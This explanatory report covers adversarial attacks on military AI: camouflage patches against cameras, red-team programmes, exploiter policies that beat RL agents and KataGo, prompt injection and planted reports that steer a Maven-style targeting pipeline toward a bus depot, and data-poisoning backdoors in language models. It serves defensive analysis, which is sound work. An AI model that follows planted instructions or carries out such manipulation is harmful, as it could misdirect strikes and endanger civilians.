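Patterns meant for a thermal camera are harder to make than printed ones. Heat spreads, which blurs the sharp edges that many adversarial patterns need, and temperatures drift during the day. To avoid both problems, *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes panels that electrically change how strongly they radiate heat without changing temperature. The panels could also switch patterns when the scene changes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used a simpler method against an easier target, with people wearing cold patches to deceive infrared pedestrian detectors.

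The benefit of a second camera against a disguise depends on how the software combines the two cameras' results. Suppose a disguise hides a vehicle from a drone's colour camera on 70% of passes and from its thermal camera on 50%, and the two failures are independent. If the software reports a vehicle whenever either camera detects one, the disguise hides the vehicle on only 35% of passes (0.7 × 0.5).

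The same rule makes decoys more likely to work. A decoy that fools each camera at those rates is reported on 85% of passes, because it needs to fool only one of them (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). Requiring both cameras to agree reverses the two figures. An army would choose the first rule if it worried most about missing a missile launcher, and the second if it worried most about striking a bus.

The failures may not be independent either. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch designed to deceive both colour and infrared detectors, using materials chosen for their colour and how they radiate heat. Its evaluation draws partly on a collection of 28,439 paired drone images. If such patches work in the field, a second camera will add less protection than the multiplication suggests.

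Software flaws can also make good sensors ineffective. Zhang and colleagues examined the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The crash was not an attack, but an enemy could exploit the same flaw with a pattern that merely makes a detector switch between "truck" and "bus". RAND recommends that the software keep tracking an object even when its classification changes.

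RAND also recommends keeping training data and model details secret and running several models at different image scales, because a patch that works at one scale will rarely work at all of them. It advises having people watch for patterns of failure so that engineers can retrain the models quickly, since an attack that the defender notices may work only once.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA (2019) had launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) before the RAND study, because existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. GARD aimed to find defences against broad classes of attack and to develop a theory of why models were vulnerable.

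Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in 2024 that the GARD programme had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

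The public products listed on DARPA's *GARD* page are mostly for testing. They include a platform for comparing defences, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of photographs of physical patches. These are useful (RAND used the toolbox to make its patches), but none is the general defence that GARD set out to find.

In SABER, the programme that followed, a red team plays the enemy and attacks complete ground vehicles and drones in the field. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, says in the briefing *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had yet combined physical disguises, attacks on AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare for such testing.

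Combining attacks matters because one can remove the protection against another. In the planned drone exercise, the red team can first use electronic warfare to cut off the human operator and then manipulate the drone's sensor input. RAND's scenario relied on people to review detections. A drone that has lost its link has no human reviewer, so a weak disguise may be enough to fool it.

SABER scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as follows:

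R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, so *P* is 0.5, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If *T* and *C* are both 0.2, *R* is about 2.6. If they are both 0.8, *R* drops to 1.6. The formula quantifies RAND's objection, since an attack that works but takes months and a lot of money gets a low score.

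SABER is less suited to measuring unintended engagements. Its main measure for the ground vehicle is average speed, and for the drone it is how often the drone fails its reconnaissance or strike mission. Hitting a bus and hitting nothing would both count as failed missions. If SABER uses only the published measures, it could rank an attack that grounds ten drones above one that makes a single drone kill civilians.

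The plan gives four months to preparation, nine to the ground vehicle, nine to the drone and two to writing up. DARPA appears to have published no results from either exercise as of early December 2026.

### Who can do the testing

In March 2025 Bastian told prospective contractors that the Pentagon had no adequate tools for this kind of red-teaming, no test ground for it and no proper guidelines for certifying the teams. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) had already advised the Air Force to add attacks on the AI itself to its usual cybersecurity tests.

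SABER is building some of that capacity through contractors. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Its claim that many AI-enabled platforms remain vulnerable is plausible, but Kitware earns money from looking for those weaknesses.

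These sums can pay for a model red team, but not for testing every drone the Pentagon buys. That testing would be the job of the armed services' own testers and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian named the office as one of SABER's partners. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The Pentagon said the cut would remove duplicated work, and the services do run their own tests. But a service that wants its drone in the field quickly has less reason than an outside office to look hard for an embarrassing failure. An office of 46 people can look closely at only a few programmes.

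Adoption is already outpacing this work. DARPA has declared the off-road driving software from its RACER programme ready to hand over to users, while the programme meant to show how to attack such vehicles is still under way. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's award to 1 February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began then, the red team will finish attacking its drone around December 2027, two months after the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating.

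## Opponents trained to beat learned decision agents: simulated command and the game of Go

Some military software chooses actions, such as which way to turn in a dogfight or where to send a tank company, whereas a detector only labels what a camera sees. Developers often build such software by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Over thousands of simulated battles, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action, to increase the total reward. In self-play, the agent practises against copies of itself.

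According to Wood and colleagues, military wargaming projects such as GhostPlay and Gamebreaker rely on this method. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) recount that an agent trained this way decisively beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course in DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight Trials. They also found that most studies simplify the sensors and many assume near-perfect radio contact between teammates. Researchers have not yet evaluated those methods under jamming.

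An enemy can attack an agent by falsifying what it observes, which requires access to its sensors or network. The enemy can also, without altering the data, behave in a way that the agent's policy handles badly. This requires no intrusion during the battle, but someone first has to find the behaviour.

### Falsified observations

Recent research has made false observations more effective by planning them as a sequence. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks were weaker because each falsification had little connection to the ones before it. In battle, a sustained deception should do more harm than a series of unrelated errors, since an army can often recover from one bad order.

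In simple simulations, an attack can stop trained agents from winning at all. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) tested an attack on agents fighting small battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one map, a team that had won every battle won none under attack. Under four older attacks, the same team still won between 6% and 32% of its battles.

It is less clear how much access such attacks need. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who can alter observations without reading them, as someone spoofing GPS or lidar might. The false data can make each agent see a different enemy as the weakest, so the team spreads its fire when it should concentrate it. But the study assumes the attacker can alter the data, which may be the hardest part of such an attack in a war.

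The most detailed military example comes from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) adapted StarCraft II to represent army units and terrain. In a scenario called TigerClaw, written by Army experts, the agent commands an armoured force that must cross a dry riverbed at one of two points and defeat the defenders. In another, set around Fort Irwin in California, the agent defends the fort.

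The agent controls five groups, including tanks, scouts and aircraft. It can order each group to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. In TigerClaw, it gains 10 points each time one of its units crosses the riverbed or an enemy unit is destroyed, and loses 10 each time one of its own units retreats across the riverbed or dies. The team trained agents with two standard algorithms, using roughly 134,000 simulated battles for PPO and roughly 376,000 for A3C. The enemy always followed a fixed script.

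The agent receives a picture of the map and a list of 287 numbers, such as units' health and positions. The simulated attacker has a full copy of the agent's neural network and uses it to calculate which small changes to these inputs would make the agent less likely to give the order it would otherwise choose. The attacker keeps the changes faint enough that a person checking the map would probably not notice them.

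In most of the tests, even very small changes sharply reduced the agent's median reward. In TigerClaw, the agent sent troops to areas without enemies or moved them back and forth around one spot. Its aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with 2% of their health, while the enemy's finished with 77%. At Fort Irwin, its forces retreated instead of pursuing the attackers and suffered only slightly more casualties than usual, but far more of the enemy survived.

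A PPO agent that had completed only about a fortieth of its training resisted the attack much better. Its network gave nearly the same order for all similar observations, so small changes made little difference. This may also have made it miss details that a good commander would act on, and it scored much lower than the fully trained agent when nobody was attacking.

The experiment is better evidence that these networks are fragile than that an enemy could use this attack. Most of the damage came from faint changes spread across the map picture. An enemy who has taken over a radar can add a false tank or move a real one, but cannot easily change every pixel of a map that the command post's own software draws. An intruder with enough network access to do that would have simpler ways to cause harm, as RAND argued about surveillance images. Dabholkar and colleagues also report no comparison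 with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the attacker's calculations.

Developers can look for such weaknesses before fielding an agent. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) uses a purpose-built strategy game, CyberStrike, to rank which observations do the most damage when falsified, and at what moment. Designers could use such a ranking to decide which inputs need a second, independent source.

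Designers can also use adversarial training, as for detectors. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) does this for a drone, making the falsifications larger as training goes on. Designers still have to guess how large the enemy's falsifications will be.

### Opponents that exploit a policy

Clean data does not protect an agent whose policy has a weakness. Researchers call the size of that weakness exploitability, the counterpart of worst-case error for a detector:

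exploitability of π = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the agent's policy, u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who uses policy σ against it, and v is the most an opponent could get against perfect play. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors for one point a round chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. Since v is 0 in this game, the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

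A large game has too many opposing strategies σ to check them all, so researchers freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. Whatever that opponent wins is a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the opponent needed more training.

Agents that practise against a single scripted opponent are especially likely to have such weaknesses. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a simulated fighter pilot against eight variations of its training opponent. The pilot did well overall but much worse in some conditions. Part of its skill came from exploiting the training opponent's rule for protecting its altitude, which a real enemy might not follow.

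Self-play gives an agent an opponent that keeps improving, but *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase each other, warns that agents can cycle through the same strategies or forget how to beat earlier ones. Training against a varied pool of opponents helps. In a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trained exploiters beat one kind of agent in 96% or 91% of fights, depending on which side the agent played. Agents trained against a pool were harder to exploit, but people could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

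There is also evidence that more self-play can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and the exploiters won less as the agent gained experience. It would be reasonable to hope that a much stronger agent, after far more self-play, would have no easily exploited weaknesses left.

### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

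Go is a good test of that hope because the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent solely in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won, almost on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the team added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

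The team trained another attacker against the protected program, and this one found a real flaw in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When an unprotected KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

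Amateurs beat both attackers, so an attacker can play poorly in general and still defeat a program that no human can match, because it only has to be good at producing one situation. Likewise, an army that knows how well an enemy fights human pilots would still know little about that enemy's ability to defeat the army's combat agent.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with, against any opponent.

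### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against a newer KataGo, and it won 47% of its games with a variation of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They examined later versions of KataGo, trained their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

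| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on known rings, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo trained on more examples, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

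Training on known positions failed because KataGo learned to handle those positions without learning the general danger of a ring. An attacker could change the ring's size or shape and win again. In a new attack, the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It played as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position prohibited that move. Training the gift attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

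The team ran the nine rounds to try to cover more variations. In each round, it trained KataGo until KataGo resisted the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat it again. The final KataGo could defeat every earlier attacker but not the last one, which was trained with 26% as much computing as KataGo. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, found the elongated ring with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo's training used. To a human player, the differences between these rings are slight, and none is much harder to defend against than the others.

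KataGo's developer had suggested another explanation. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this could make large rings hard to judge. The vision transformer was a test of this explanation. It had the same weakness, so convolutional networks cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that trains only against opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

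The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. When the nine-round KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the elongated ring's success rate fell to 4%, and further training barely raised it. Teaching KataGo to resist a known attack also took little computing. Finding a new attack took about 18 times as much, which limited how many the team could include in training. Faster ways of finding attacks might therefore help defenders, who could train a program against many more of them before releasing it.

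### From the board to the battlefield

An enemy cannot play thousands of practice games against a drone in service, so it would need a working copy of the drone's software. It could get one by recovering a crashed drone, stealing the software from a developer or finding that the drone uses a public model.

The enemy would also need a realistic simulator. The rules of Go are exact, while a simulated battle only approximates weather, radio delays and the behaviour of frightened soldiers, so a trick that works in simulation may fail in a real battle. Skills learned in simulation do sometimes transfer. *AgilePE* trained a pursuer and an evader in simulation, then flew both on real quadrotors without retraining them.

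An enemy without a copy of the target system could practise against a similar one and hope that both have the same weakness. The ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which would be poor odds for a military operation. But Pelrine understood why the trick worked, so he could adapt it and beat Leela Zero too. An enemy's pilots might likewise study one captured drone and learn how to fight related ones.

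Drones that run the same policy share its weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one can defeat the rest until someone updates them. Minor updates may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that their attack on the latest KataGo also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, though not on a much earlier one.

In some ways, a military decision agent should be easier to exploit than a Go program. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy on a battlefield can hide, feint, retreat or send in decoys. Military agents are also unlikely to be as dominant in war as KataGo is in Go. But a Go attacker that fails can start another game, while a failed ambush gets people killed and may reveal the trick.

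Human review helps most when there is time for it. An officer who sees a planning agent move the same tanks back and forth can reject its orders, just as an amateur Go player can see the danger of the ring, but a dogfight is too fast for such review. The officer also can't rely on the agent's own estimate of success as a warning, given how confident KataGo was just before losing.

These experiments measured whether an opponent could defeat the agents, not whether it could provoke unintended engagements. The TigerClaw reward counted only military units and ground gained, and the map had no civilians, so the results cannot show whether an enemy could make such an agent fire on a bus. Testers could find out by adding civilian vehicles to the simulation and rewarding the trained opponent each time the agent hits one.

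## Language models in military planning: poisoned training data and planted inputs

The agents in the TigerClaw experiment gave orders to simulated troops by themselves. In a real war, American commanders mostly use decision-support software, and a person gives the order. Some of this software now includes a large language model, a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model lets officers ask questions in plain English and get answers in prose. An enemy can corrupt the text the model learns from or the reports it reads during the war.

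### The Maven Smart System in 2026

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with several technology companies during a series of exercises. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

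CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists drone video, radar and intercepted signals among the data that may matter to a targeting decision. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds satellites and social media posts. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* puts the number of data sources at more than 150. Maven combines these into a single picture of the battlefield. It can then nominate targets, identify weapons within reach, pass on the strike order and help assess the damage.

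People review this work at several points. Analysts check the AI's image labels, according to CSIS. In an example from IAPS, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options, and an officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) begins by quoting Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

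Outsiders know less about the language model's role. According to IAPS, Maven reportedly includes Claude, an Anthropic model. Wood and colleagues write that developers advertise such models for drafting reports and briefings and explaining other software's findings. They also complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it, so accounts of strikes arranged in a few clicks may be exaggerated.

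### One false report, from a social media post to a strike

Suppose an enemy wants American forces to bomb a bus depot, because the deaths would turn an allied government against the war. In a hypothetical system of this kind, the deception could work as follows:

1. **Planting.** The enemy uses five accounts to post that soldiers moved missile launchers into the depot overnight and sent the drivers home. The system collects the posts along with thousands of others.
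2. **Retrieval.** An analyst asks which sites in the district might be hiding launchers. The model can't read everything at once, so a search tool first selects the passages closest in meaning to the question. It ranks them by relevance and not by truth, and the enemy wrote the posts to be relevant.
3. **Summary.** The model condenses the posts into one line: several residents report launchers at the depot. This describes the posts accurately, but it leaves out that all five accounts are a week old.
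4. **Matching.** The software looks for supporting evidence and finds a satellite image of long vehicles under covers. An analyst checks the label "long vehicles, covered" and confirms it, correctly.
5. **Recommendation.** The depot goes onto the target list with a high confidence score. The estimate of civilian deaths is low because the posts said the drivers had left.
6. **Approval.** The officer sees a target that both witnesses and imagery appear to support, and signs.

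The enemy never broke into a computer. It could also have deceived a sensor, for instance by placing beside the depot the kind of radio transmitter that launcher crews use. That would cost more than five social media accounts, but analysts tend to trust an intercepted signal more than a stranger's post.

The worst mistake is the one in the summary, where five posts by one author become "several residents". The effect is easiest to see in the rule for combining evidence, which works with odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

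odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more likely a report is if the launchers are there than if they are not. Suppose the chance of launchers at the depot is 1% before the five posts appear, and each post has an L of 3. If the posts are independent, they multiply the odds by 243 (3^5), and the chance rises to 71%. If one person wrote all five, they count as a single report, and the chance rises only to about 3%.

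Maven may not calculate confidence this way, but any program or person that counts reports without checking who wrote them will make the same mistake. Software that collects from more than 150 sources has many chances to make it.

### Planted instructions

The posts about the depot contained lies but no instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it. This is possible because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one continuous text, whereas ordinary software can keep commands and data strictly apart. Developers train models to obey only the rules and the user, but this training can fail.

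An instruction planted in an intercepted email might lead the model to describe a doubtful source as confirmed, or to leave a report out of its summary. The omission would be harder to catch because nothing in the summary would point to the missing report.

Even a low success rate may offer little protection, because attackers can easily plant a lot of text. If each of 500 planted documents had an independent 0.5% chance of working (an invented rate), the chance that at least one worked would be 92%. The true figure would be lower, because if one hidden instruction fails, similar ones will probably fail too.

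An enemy who plants text for Maven to collect may never learn whether it worked, whereas someone attacking a public chatbot sees each answer and can adjust the next attempt. If Maven runs on a commercial model, however, the enemy can practise on the public version. Success rates from chatbot tests are a poor guide to how often attacks would work in a command post, where the documents, the tools and the attacker's knowledge all differ. IAPS warns that the commercial models in these systems may not have been tested enough for security.

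Designers can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. One model could read the untrusted text and fill in a fixed form for each document, listing the place, time, source and claim. Another program, which never sees the original text, would then work from the forms. A hidden instruction could still falsify an entry in a form, but it could not easily reach the part of the system that sends strike orders.

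### The 250-document experiment

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, so an enemy who plants text on the web early enough may get it into a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest data-poisoning experiment up to that time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

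The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not weaken the attack.

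Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with the study's result. It uses the study's average of 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) per poisoned document and its standard training length of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents, as share of the text |
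|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, larger models are easier to poison, because their developers collect text from more places and give an attacker more chances to slip those documents in. Larger models would be safer if the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, since few attackers can get 155,000 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than this attack requires.

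An attack with 250 poisoned samples will not always work. TNO's backdoor in a vehicle detector mostly failed with nearly 300 poisoned images, a fifth of the total. The leading commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the number stays constant at their size.

The experiment's more serious limit is that the backdoor only produced gibberish. An officer would notice at once and stop using the system. Losing the system in the middle of an attack could still be harmful, especially if the enemy chose the moment by putting the trigger phrase into posts or radio messages that the system collects. But garbled text is much less dangerous than a plausible recommendation to bomb a bus depot. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents.

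They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Earlier evidence is mixed. In another of their experiments, a trigger made a half-trained model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Their tests on fine-tuning more closely resemble a military danger. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The team taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

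The Pentagon already uses commercial models tuned for military work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The training examples used for this tuning may be secret, which keeps most outsiders away from them. A disloyal contractor with access to a few hundred examples would be much better placed to poison the model than a stranger posting on the web.

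### Corrupting data as a strategy

Bresnick and Probasco argue that as armies make more use of AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy, which could have profound effects on civilians who use the same data. Merchant ships, for example, broadcast their positions so that others can avoid them, and Wood and colleagues list these broadcasts among the inputs of another Palantir system. A navy that broadcasts the positions of ships that don't exist to confuse an enemy's software would also confuse the crews of nearby merchant ships.

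Bresnick and Probasco note that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. If the United States poisoned the models Iran relies on, it could be poisoning products that hospitals, schools and the Pentagon also use.

Civilians have already suffered from attacks on the buildings that house data. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain early in the Gulf conflict, and CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports moderate damage but widespread disruption, including to banking. Lawyers are still working out when such buildings are lawful targets. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions that Russian and Ukrainian attacks have raised. Corrupted data could be worse for civilians in one respect, because it is harder to notice than a physical attack and its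 users may go on trusting it for years.

In a June 2025 Lieber Institute post, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues for secretly poisoning rival militaries' training data, beginning in peacetime if necessary. He would run the poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. Agents with access to a foreign laboratory, supplier or dataset might poison the data more effectively than hackers.

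Conti's best argument is that poisoned data could help American forces even if it does not work as planned. An enemy who suspects that its targeting software is corrupt may hesitate or go back to slower human methods. Checking a whole dataset also takes far more work than altering part of it.

The legal case is weaker. A presidential finding deals with American law but does not make the operation lawful under international law. Conti treats the main principles of the law of war, such as sparing civilians and avoiding excessive harm to them, as guidance in peacetime rather than binding rules. But the poisoned model would do its damage in wartime, when those rules are binding. Whoever approved the operation would have to judge the risk to civilians years earlier, without knowing which weapons would use the model or where.

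If American agents taught a foreign drone's detector to overlook American tanks, the drone might attack something else, such as a bus. Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but attackers do not have such precise control. In TNO's experiment, the false labels also caused mistakes on images without the trigger.

Conti concedes several practical objections. Rivals can retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system kills civilians, its owner could blame the United States, perhaps with evidence. Wider use of poisoning could also erode trust in AI worldwide. Conti believes national security justifies these risks.

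A commander would also be unwise to rely on the backdoor in battle, because the attackers could seldom check whether it had survived retraining. People copy public datasets, so an altered image could end up in an American or allied model. The risk of accidental escalation would be most serious if the corrupted system helped to warn of a nuclear attack. The proposal makes most sense against a closed military dataset that nobody else uses, but such datasets are the hardest to reach.

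### Whether an approving officer is enough

Officials often respond to concerns about these systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends partly on how much time that person has. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about one every four minutes, day and night. Many officers shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

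The Army's ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a CSET report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The 18th Airborne Corps has shown that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An analyst might well need longer than that to discover that five accounts belong to one person.

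The CSET report described the old process as inefficient and prone to error. The 2,000 people involved were tired and made mistakes, but those mistakes were scattered. A falsehood in a shared system reaches everyone at once, and fewer people are in a position to notice it.

People also tend to defer to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

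The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained officer would approve a false target. It suggests that a short introduction to AI may not help and could even make a sceptic trust the software too much. That is a guess, because the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned.

Reliable software may make the problem worse. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on work by John Zerilli and others, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. An officer whose system is wrong once in five times will check everything, but checking feels like a waste of time when the system is wrong once in 1,000 times. An enemy with a single well-made falsehood would therefore rather attack the more reliable system.

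Military planning advice is harder to check than an image detector's labels. An officer can look at the picture to see whether a vehicle labeled as a tank is one, but has no similar way to check a prediction that the enemy will attack from the north. Pfaff points out that even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. Planning software with data corrupted by an enemy could give bad advice for months without anyone being able to prove it.

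Requiring an officer's approval is still worthwhile, because the officer will reject gibberish and absurd targets, may know things that are not in the data, and can be held responsible. But the officer is least able to catch false information that looks like everything else on the screen, which is what a competent enemy would produce.

### Provenance, independent sources, purchasing rules and training

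Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. Watson argues that armed forces should treat trusted data pipelines as a form of combat power, alongside munitions. Provenance works well for an army's own sensors. A drone can sign its video digitally, and the command post can reject any footage with a missing or broken signature.

It is less useful for open sources, because a signature on a post shows which account it came from, not whether it is true, and a signed photo can still show a decoy. The number of sources is also a problem. Blake argues in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that many entry points make it harder to verify that nobody has tampered with the data, and that without this certainty armies will fall back on the slower methods AI was supposed to replace.

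In the depot example, the case for the target would have looked much weaker if the officer's screen had shown "five posts, all from accounts created last week" instead of "several residents". This fairly easy change to how the software presents its evidence could provide most of the benefit of tracking provenance.

Independent sources protect against more kinds of attack, because an enemy has to corrupt several at once and keep the lies consistent. But the sources must actually be independent. The satellite image of the depot came from a separate sensor but added almost nothing, because it could not distinguish a covered bus from a covered launcher. A useful rule would require at least one source that could have disproved the claim, such as a drone flight low enough to see under the covers.

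The Pentagon is moving its analysis onto one platform. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A single system is easier to secure and update than ten, but two separate systems may disagree about a target, which can warn staff that one of them is wrong.

Purchasing rules could address problems that no officer can see, such as a backdoor in a model. Directive 3000.09 does not help much because it leaves out most decision-support software. IAPS wants the Pentagon to extend the directive and to buy only systems that resist manipulation and produce a readable record of their reasoning. Such a record helps investigators after a bad strike, but beforehand it may only make a false target more convincing, since it would list the planted posts and the satellite image as reasons.

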